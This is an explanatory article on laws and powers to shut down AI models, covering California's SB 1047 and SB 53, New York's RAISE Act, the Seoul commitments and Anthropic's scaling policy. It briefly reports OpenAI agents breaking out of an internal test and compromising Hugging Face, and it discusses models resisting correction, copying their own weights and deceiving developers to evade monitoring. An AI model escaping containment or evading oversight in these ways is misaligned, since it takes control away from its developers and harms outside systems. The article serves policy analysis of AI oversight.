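# Legal requirements and government powers to order a full shutdown of an AI model

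## What can "shutting down" an AI model mean in law?

The law on shutting down artificial intelligence (AI) models includes rules that require companies to be able to stop a model and powers that let a government or court order them to do so. Journalists and legislators often call both "kill switches". Little of this law exists yet. The legal scholar Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveyed forty national laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping in seven of them. Even so, in June 2026 a US export-control order, issued under rules not written for AI shutdowns, led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models from users worldwide for 18 days.

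Legislators use "shutdown" for several different acts. They may want a company to stop building a model, stop running it, destroy it, close it to customers or leave one country's market. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of what a model consists of and where it runs.

### Weights, training and inference

A general-purpose AI model is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and training sets these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts guided, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it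 further on a smaller, more specific body of material. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Once training ends, the weights are a file. Inference means running the model from that file to answer a question or carry out a task. Much of the legal difficulty arises because anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and copying the file is no harder than copying any other file of that size.

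The developers of most of the strongest models do not release the weights. Customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on the company's servers, and only the answer is sent back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that a company hosting its model this way can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer or discontinue the model, but has none of these controls over a copy that someone else has downloaded.

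Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). If OpenAI wanted to withdraw the model, Hugging Face could take down the page, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

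A model also differs from the product around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An AI agent is also a system, with extra software that lets the model use tools, such as a browser or a firm's ordering software, and work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. An order to stop "the model" can therefore have different results from an order to stop "the service".

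### One model, five ways to stop it

An invented example shows how much the acts differ. A company called Marlow runs a model, Heron, on servers in Virginia and Ireland and sells access to it in forty countries. A bank has built an agent on Heron that orders supplies. A hospital has a licence to run a copy of Heron on its own machines. Marlow has published the weights of Heron Mini, a smaller derivative (a model made by copying or modifying another), and is training a successor, Heron 2, from scratch.

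If Marlow stops training, work on Heron 2 stops, but the partly trained weights stay on Marlow's disks and users can keep using Heron as before. A rule that covers only training therefore affects only future models.

Stopping inference is closest to the everyday idea of switching something off. Heron no longer answers anyone from Marlow's servers, though Marlow can reverse this by loading the weights again. The hospital's copy keeps working, and so does every downloaded Heron Mini. The bank's agent is a harder case because its program runs on a server that belongs to the bank or a cloud company. The program keeps running without Heron, and the orders it has already sent will go through. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. Halting it at any one of these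 is only a partial shutdown. Even cutting the power leaves the effects outside the data centre in place, and it may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

Ending user access is narrower. Marlow can close every customer's account while its own staff keep using Heron for research on the same servers. Closing accounts may be enough if the worry is that criminals are misusing Heron. It does little about loss of control, where a system pursues aims its developer never intended and resists correction, because that can begin inside the company. Perez recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test, and 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Closing customers' accounts would not have stopped the agents, because OpenAI itself was testing them.

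Withdrawal from one market ends supply in one jurisdiction. Marlow might block its customers in the European Union and keep serving everyone else. Depending on the wording of the order, the servers in Ireland might still compute answers for customers in Brazil. A limited order can also end access for people it does not cover. The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

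Deleting the weights is the only step that Marlow cannot undo without training the model again, provided it finds every backup. The hospital's copy and Heron Mini survive this step too. Deletion also destroys evidence, and at least one proposal would forbid it for that or a similar reason. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would require a company that received a shutdown order to preserve the weights.

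Bills have combined these acts in different ways. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed, defined a "full shutdown" as an end to the training of a covered model (one above the bill's size thresholds) and to the operation of the model and all derivatives that its developer controls. For Heron, this definition would cover any further training and every copy on Marlow's servers, but not the downloaded copies of Heron Mini. Whether it would cover the hospital's copy depends on what "controlled" means. The House bill lists four actions: stopping inference, ending user access, suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shutting the technology down. It does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what the fourth action adds to the first.

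Other measures stop well short of a shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, listed blocking some users, capping the number of requests, disabling a capability, and barring certain uses. It divided shutdown, the most severe response, into removal from the market, powering off the relevant part of the data centre, destruction of the model, and a moratorium on bringing it back before an independent review. The argument for milder measures is that people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica within three days, before many businesses had built anything on them. But if Heron helps to run an emergency service, a total stop could cause deaths, and an official with no milder option may hesitate to order one.

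Cutting off the electricity is a separate category because it affects a whole building, including anything else running there. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. On-site backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

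### Four legal forms

A shutdown capability duty requires a developer to be able to stop its model, even if no one ever orders it to. Marlow would have to build and maintain the controls, but no official would gain the right to use them. The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty for systems it classes as high-risk, which must have a stop button or equivalent. Perez points out that no public authority has any power over the button.

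A shutdown order is a binding command from a government body or a court. The power to issue one need not come from a law about AI. Compliance depends on existing controls. If Marlow has no way to cut off only one group of customers, an order to do so means it must either disobey or cut off everyone. Anthropic was in roughly this position in June 2026.

A ban on deployment forbids a company to release or use a model in stated circumstances. SB 1047 contained one alongside its capability duty, for models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. The company has to judge whether the ban covers its own model, and the state typically enforces the ban afterwards through a lawsuit or a fine. A ban on releasing Heron 2 would not by itself require Marlow to stop training it, and it would not give Marlow a way to withdraw Heron once that model was in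 use.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that does not by itself create a legal duty. Marlow could announce that it will never deploy a model whose risks it cannot control, and later revise that promise. Perez read the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay or withhold development or deployment, but none to halt a model already running.

The House bill puts a capability duty and a power to give orders in separate subsections, and there is some evidence that a country needs both. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. In 632 of those 972, a stop was conceivable but lacked either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases).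 Among agents and other autonomous systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

These proportions are unreliable. Perez counted deepfakes and similar material as legal gaps by convention, which raises the legal share, and the two language models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. Half of the 30 technical gaps among autonomous systems involved vehicles, which have little in common with a model on a server. But both kinds of gap occur often enough that a law providing only the authority to order a shutdown, or only the capacity to carry one out, would leave some dangerous systems running.

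### Questions to ask of any shutdown power

Perez asks what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) raises similar problems for American lawmakers. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, adds practical matters, such as who holds the shutdown control and how to verify that the shutdown worked. Seven questions cover most of these issues for the purpose of comparing laws.

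1. Who may give the order? It may be a minister, an agency or a court, and some laws leave the decision to the company. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides the job: after a serious incident developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system themselves, and state agencies may also require a suspension or recall.

2. On what trigger? A law can require actual harm, a risk of harm or a breach of some other duty. It can also leave the matter open: the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the June 2026 order "standardless". A strict trigger has its own cost, since officials may have to decide before they have all the information, as Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), notes.

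3. Against whom? The party able to carry out a stop need not be the developer, as Feldgoise and colleagues stress. For the bank's agent it could be Marlow, the bank or a cloud company, and an order addressed to the wrong one achieves little.

4. Covering which copies? An order to Marlow plainly covers Marlow's own servers. The wording and the court's jurisdiction decide whether it also covers the hospital's copy, a derivative or a server abroad. No wording retrieves a file that strangers have downloaded.

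5. How fast? The physical part can be quick. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff can be a matter of unplugging a cable, while doing the same on a global scale would be close to impossible. The legal part may be slower, especially where an official has to go to court first.

6. With what penalty? Shutting down a model costs its owner customers and ground to competitors, and Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch even if they had one. A fine smaller than the lost revenue would not change that calculation.

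7. With what review? An unjustified order also does harm, to the company and to everyone who relies on the model. A law has to settle who can challenge an order, whether the model stays off in the meantime, and what has to happen before it may run again. Perez found that existing provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the conditions for restarting.

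## What would California's SB 1047 have required, and what became law instead?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to build a means of shutdown before training began. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which has no shutdown duty. New York's similar RAISE Act appears to have none either.

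### Which models the bill covered

The bill applied only to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own cheap chips could not stay under the limit by counting only what it had spent.

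The smallest computing cluster that the bill regulated could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, and would take eleven or twelve days at that speed to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations for models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that amount, so as far as legislators knew, no existing model had reached the threshold.

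Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an existing covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would also have created a new covered model and taken on all the duties of its developer. Below that level, the original developer would have remained responsible. The Assembly committee doubted that this threshold was set correctly, because a little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. OpenAI had told its customers that a model's behaviour starts to shift after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). By comparison, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures.

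From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the two computing figures by regulation, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

### The duty to be able to shut down

The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of three things together.

1. *The training of a covered model.* A developer had to be able to halt a training run that was still in progress, before there was any product to withdraw.

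2. *A covered model controlled by a developer.* This clause covered the finished model on the developer's own servers, including when only the developer's staff were using it. The model had to stop operating, but nothing in the definition required anyone to delete the weights.

3. *All covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.* Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone had modified without fine-tuning.

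Read literally, the third clause did not cover a developer's own fine-tuned copy if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or less, because a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only above that amount. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the June 2024 text had no such cost condition and the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes derivatives simply as copies or modified versions. A court might have closed the gap by treating the copy as a covered model in its own right, since its training still included the original 10^26 operations.

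The bill did not define "controlled" either, so it is unclear whether the duty would have covered the hospital's licensed copy of Heron. Wiener explained the duty in terms of possession, which would exclude that copy. But if the licence let Marlow disable the software remotely, a lawyer could argue that Marlow still controlled it.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before beginning a model's initial training. That timing makes sense if the concern is losing control of a model during training. The bill did not define "promptly" as a number of hours, and its sponsors pointed out in their summary that it did not prescribe a method. A company that ran its model only on its own servers could probably have complied with controls it already had. The bill did not require a developer to be able to cut off one group of customers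 while still serving the rest, which is the control that Anthropic lacked in June 2026.

The bill would also have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. It did not rank this risk against the danger from the model, so a developer could have considered the risk and still decided either to shut the model down or to wait.

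Third, the bill would have required every developer of a covered model to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail the conditions under which the developer would enact a full shutdown. The bill set no minimum conditions, so each developer would have chosen its own. The developer would then have had to implement the protocol as written, publish a redacted copy, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

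This is the closest the bill came to specifying when a developer had to shut down a model. A company would have broken the law if it wrote that it would shut down any model caught copying its own weights to an outside server, then let such a model keep running. A company could have avoided that risk by writing weak conditions. The bill partly addressed this by letting courts compare a developer's protocol with those of other developers of similarly powerful models when judging whether it had taken reasonable care. A company could also have amended its protocol, provided it published any material change within 30 days.

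The developer's duties did not apply where they would strictly conflict with the terms of a contract with the federal government.

### The duty on computing clusters

Many developers rent computing power, and the bill placed separate duties on the companies that supply it. It defined a computing cluster as machines that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could train AI. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company operating the cluster had to collect the customer's identity and payment details, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records for seven years.

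The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". This duty was broader than the developer's in one respect, because once a customer had crossed the threshold, it applied to machines running any of that customer's models, including those too small to be covered. In the June 2024 draft, the duty applied only to machines used to train a covered model.

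With both duties in force, the developer of a model on rented machines and the operator of those machines would each have been able to shut it down. The operator could then have acted if the developer could not or would not. But the bill did not say when an operator should do so, and the penalties for lacking the ability were small. They would have been up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for a related series.

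### What a court could have ordered

The final bill would not have let the Governor, an agency or the Attorney General order a model shut down. The Attorney General could have brought a civil lawsuit over a violation and asked a judge for remedies including an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), damages, and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could probably have ordered a full shutdown under these provisions, though the final text never mentions one as a remedy.

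Earlier drafts of SB 1047 explicitly let courts order a full shutdown. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 1047* (2024), written for an April hearing, lists this and the deletion of a model and its weights among the remedies, available only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener removed both remedies in August. Nathan Calvin, writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, said the change brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He thought this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary".

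The Attorney General would also have needed a violation to sue over. The most useful provision for this was the ban on using a covered model, or making it available, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight and the conduct would be a crime if a person did it. The ban had no time limit, so a developer that discovered such a risk a year after release would presumably have had to stop supplying the model, and a court could have ordered it to.

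However, the ban would not have covered use solely for training or reasonable evaluation. The OpenAI agents that broke out in July 2026 were part of an internal test, so in such a case the Attorney General might have had to rely on other provisions, such as the duty to take reasonable care against critical harms or the duty to follow the protocol. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state would then have had to prepare a case and persuade a judge. Courts can grant temporary injunctions quickly by the standards of litigation, but this process would have been poorly suited to an emergency lasting minutes or hours.

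A court could also have imposed a fine if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for a later violation. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

An early draft would have created a Frontier Model Division with a committee to advise the Governor on when to proclaim a state of emergency over AI and what to do in one. The committee would only have advised on emergency powers the Governor already had. By June, the bill called only for guidance on which events were likely to amount to an emergency, and in August Wiener dropped the division.

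### How the shutdown duty changed in drafting

In the April version, the duty depended on a "positive safety determination". Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would have a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon that could cause mass casualties. If it could, it was exempt from most of the bill. Otherwise, it had to put safeguards in place, including what the Senate committee called a "kill switch".

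The California Chamber of Commerce objected that this was a catch-22, since nobody can test a model before training it. The Senate committee replied that the bill only required developers to decide whether they could make the determination, and that those who could not make it could still train the model with safeguards. The committee expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination, so the exemption would probably have helped few of them at the start, and most covered models would have needed a kill switch.

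Legislators later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", and in June the Assembly committee abolished it, so every covered model would have needed a shutdown capability. Two other changes at about the same time narrowed the duty. One removed a test that could cover a model for performing as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, and added the $100 million minimum. The other limited which copies a developer had to be able to stop.

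The April wording on shutdown had caused alarm. The Senate committee summarised it as the ability to stop a model "including all copies and derivative models, on all computers and storage devices". The text was narrower, covering only computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", but that person could be anybody. The next draft replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models supplied under open licences that anyone can accept, which it described as licences neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated.

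The Chamber of Commerce called this exclusion hard to interpret and insufficient. The Assembly committee then replaced the definition with a short one that included derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer". The committee explained that a developer could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself. The June text still had two flaws. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the three items, so the ability to stop one might have been enough, and it applied the control condition only to derivatives. The final text uses "all" and applies the condition to the covered model as well.

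### The open-source objection

These changes responded to developers who release their models' weights. They complained that a duty to shut down copies held by other people would amount to a ban on release. The Chamber of Commerce added that developers might be liable for uses they could not prevent. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), published in June by the International Center for Law & Economics, described the bill as "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

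Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, was the most prominent politician to take up the point. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could turn off at any time (Lofgren, 2024).

Four days later, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that Lofgren had misdescribed the provision. He wrote that a developer had to be able to shut down only a model in its own possession, and that once it had published the weights it was "no longer responsible" for stopping other people's copies. The amended text and the sponsors' summary both support Wiener on this point. In June, the Assembly committee had also assured open-source developers that the models they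 downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

Lofgren's argument about entrepreneurs is weak for a different reason. A business that builds on a model hosted by its developer already runs the risk that the developer will withdraw it. A business that has downloaded the weights does not run that risk, and SB 1047 would not have changed that.

The ban on dangerous models still gave open-source developers grounds for concern because it covered derivatives. A developer cannot take back weights after learning that someone has modified them for harm, so it would have needed confidence in advance that no such modification posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener's August amendments eased this concern by limiting the bill to harms that the developer's own conduct had caused or materially enabled. *SB 1047 is Amended*, a critical essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, nevertheless described the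 result as "a kind of purgatory for open models".

Some supporters thought the concession went too far. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that developers had no duty to shut down copies held by others, and thought this had always been the intention. But he pointed out that a shutdown duty is meant to prevent models that nobody can shut down. The bill offered no solution to this problem. It required a shutdown capability where feasible, and relied on the ban to keep the most dangerous weights from being published.

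### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) did not mention the shutdown duty in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He gave three main reasons for the veto.

One of Newsom's objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The objection has some merit, because the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum, and the price of computing was falling. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations might already cost as little as $70 million. A model at the computing threshold could therefore have escaped the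 bill on cost alone. The coalition similarly complained in its letter that a competitor who trained an equivalent model six months later might face no regulation.

Newsom's objection that small models can also be dangerous is an incomplete reason for rejecting the bill. If they are dangerous, the remedy is to cover them too, since leaving large models unregulated addresses neither danger. Newsom would presumably answer that a bad framework is hard to replace once adopted. But SB 53, which he signed the following year, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to the richest developers.

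Newsom also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", regardless of where and how people used a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Regulating by use is sensible for a program that screens job applicants, where the danger comes from the use. It fits less well with a general-purpose model, because the same model can write recipes for one customer and might help another make a pathogen. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argued that restrictions on use come too late for such a system, because no one can enforce them on its users or on the system itself. SB 53 does not distinguish between high-risk and low-risk settings either.

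Newsom's remaining reason was a lack of evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. Lofgren had likewise warned that the science of AI safety was at an early stage and that standard tests for catastrophic capabilities did not exist. This objection is stronger against the ban, which required developers to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, than against the shutdown duty. A developer can build the ability to shut down a model without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, and that ability doesn't interrupt service unless someone uses it.

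Wiener replied on social media that the veto left companies that are building a powerful technology facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to provide the missing analysis. The California Governor's Office named three leaders in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024): the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and published their report in 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's office highlighted evidence that AI companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat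 categories".

Wiener's next bill drew on the report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, credits the working group with "sound principles for policy" and cites its report as a sign that AI could pose catastrophic risks. The law relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

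| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None |
| Written shutdown conditions | Required | None; the framework must cover responses to critical safety incidents |
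| Models posing an unreasonable risk | Ban on use and release | No ban |
| Computing clusters | Customer checks and a shutdown capability | No duties |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None; the framework must describe any use of third parties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
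| Injunctions | Available for violations | Specified only for whistleblower cases |

SB 53 also kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. It dropped the Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the state's regulations.

SB 53 requires developers to report some losses of control. The law lists a frontier model evading the control of its developer or user as one way a catastrophic risk can arise, and it defines a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as a "critical safety incident". A loss of control that injured nobody would not meet that definition, but it might fall under a separate category of incident that covers models deceiving their developers to subvert monitoring. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which reviews the reports and may pass them to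 other authorities but has no power under the act to stop the model.

A large developer could still bind itself to some extent under SB 53, because the act penalises large developers that do not comply with their own frameworks. If a developer's framework promised to shut down a model that tried to copy its own weights, failing to do so would violate the act. SB 1047 would have required every developer to write such a condition, whereas SB 53 leaves the choice to the company. The company can also change its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

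Only the Attorney General can sue for that fine. The act does not provide for an injunction against a model, so a state lawyer who wanted a court to halt one would need a basis in another law. Cities and counties cannot supply one through ordinances on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, because SB 53 overrides any adopted from 2025 onwards.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York similarly narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, but after the legislature had passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, the law firm Davis Polk explains. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed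 the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047. It required developers to have a safety and security protocol and make it available, without redactions, to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists a yearly independent audit. The core duty to have a safety plan survived, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the reports now go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The audit duty seems to have been dropped, since Senator Scott Wiener's office describes a 2026 Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, as the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

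The amended RAISE Act is close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. The final definitions in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* use the same words as California's to cover a loss of control causing death or bodily injury. California's framework involves no shutdown capability, so New York's presumably doesn't either, and none of these accounts mentions a power to halt a model.

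The main uncertainty is the new office's authority to make rules. SB 53 gives California's regulators that authority only for narrow purposes. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), warns that parts of the act are "a marked departure" from California's law. The office might require more detail about how developers respond to incidents, including whether and how they would shut a model down. A rule allowing the office to order a shutdown would be much harder to defend in court, because the office can only make rules to implement the act, which is mainly about disclosure.

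## Do the 2024 Seoul commitments oblige any company to stop?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul that in extreme circumstances they would not develop or deploy a dangerous model. The promise created no legal duty. Each company sets its own limits and decides whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic has since made its promise to delay depend on what its competitors do. Companies halted some training and releases in 2026, but mostly for reasons other than a model crossing one of these limits.

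### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the promises as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the first signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government (2024) added more organisations to its page on the commitments in February 2025.

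Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them. A company may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, or other factors such as the safeguards in place. Marlow, the invented developer of Heron, might set a threshold at the point where Heron could guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent.

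The fourth of the eight numbered paragraphs contains two promises about stopping. Under the first, companies set out processes to continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risks are those that remain after safeguards. The second promise is stronger but meant for extreme cases. If no safeguard can bring the risks below the thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

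A dangerous capability alone therefore does not oblige a company to stop a model. If Marlow found that Heron 2 could help with nerve agents, it could add filters, conclude that they worked and release the model. The second promise applies only if no safeguard would be good enough. It does not yet apply to a company that expects to find an adequate safeguard next month, though under the first promise that company should still wait.

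The commitments are less clear about a model already in use, because they do not define "deploy". If the word means only releasing a model, Marlow could discover the danger a year after release and keep Heron running. If it also means continuing to supply the model, Marlow would have to withdraw it. The company policies that Perez read also contain no promise to halt a running model.

The company sets the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed one. It must explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all", so it could comply by saying that they don't take part. The commitments call for internal accountability and public transparency, but they provide no body to hear complaints and no penalty for breaking a promise. They also allow a company to change its approach if it publishes the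 change and its reasons, so a company whose model was about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold and explain why.

### How many companies complied

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. It therefore omits at least four of the original sixteen signatories, and more if any of the twelve joined later or never signed. This is a rough measure of compliance, since METR may have left out a document that a signatory considers sufficient.

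An early edition covered three policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's mitigations were insufficient. It is much harder to tell whether a company would honour such a condition. An outsider would need to know the company's test results, how well its safeguards worked and what its managers concluded, and companies publish only part of this.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

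Anthropic had already promised, before the Seoul commitments, to stop under certain conditions. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of required protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the requirement that Anthropic "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. A revised version in October 2024 kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That commitment was close to the Seoul wording and did not depend on what anyone else did.

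Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations call for strong arguments that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe, but the company writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

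An appendix contains what remains of the promise to delay:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
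- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" has a narrow meaning here. A model qualifies only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon would not alone qualify a model. For a model with that ability, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, but does not say it would stop if they failed.

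Anthropic's promises to delay also don't cover a likely situation, in which it and two competitors are closely matched and one competitor is careless about safety. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not every competitor has strong safety measures.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

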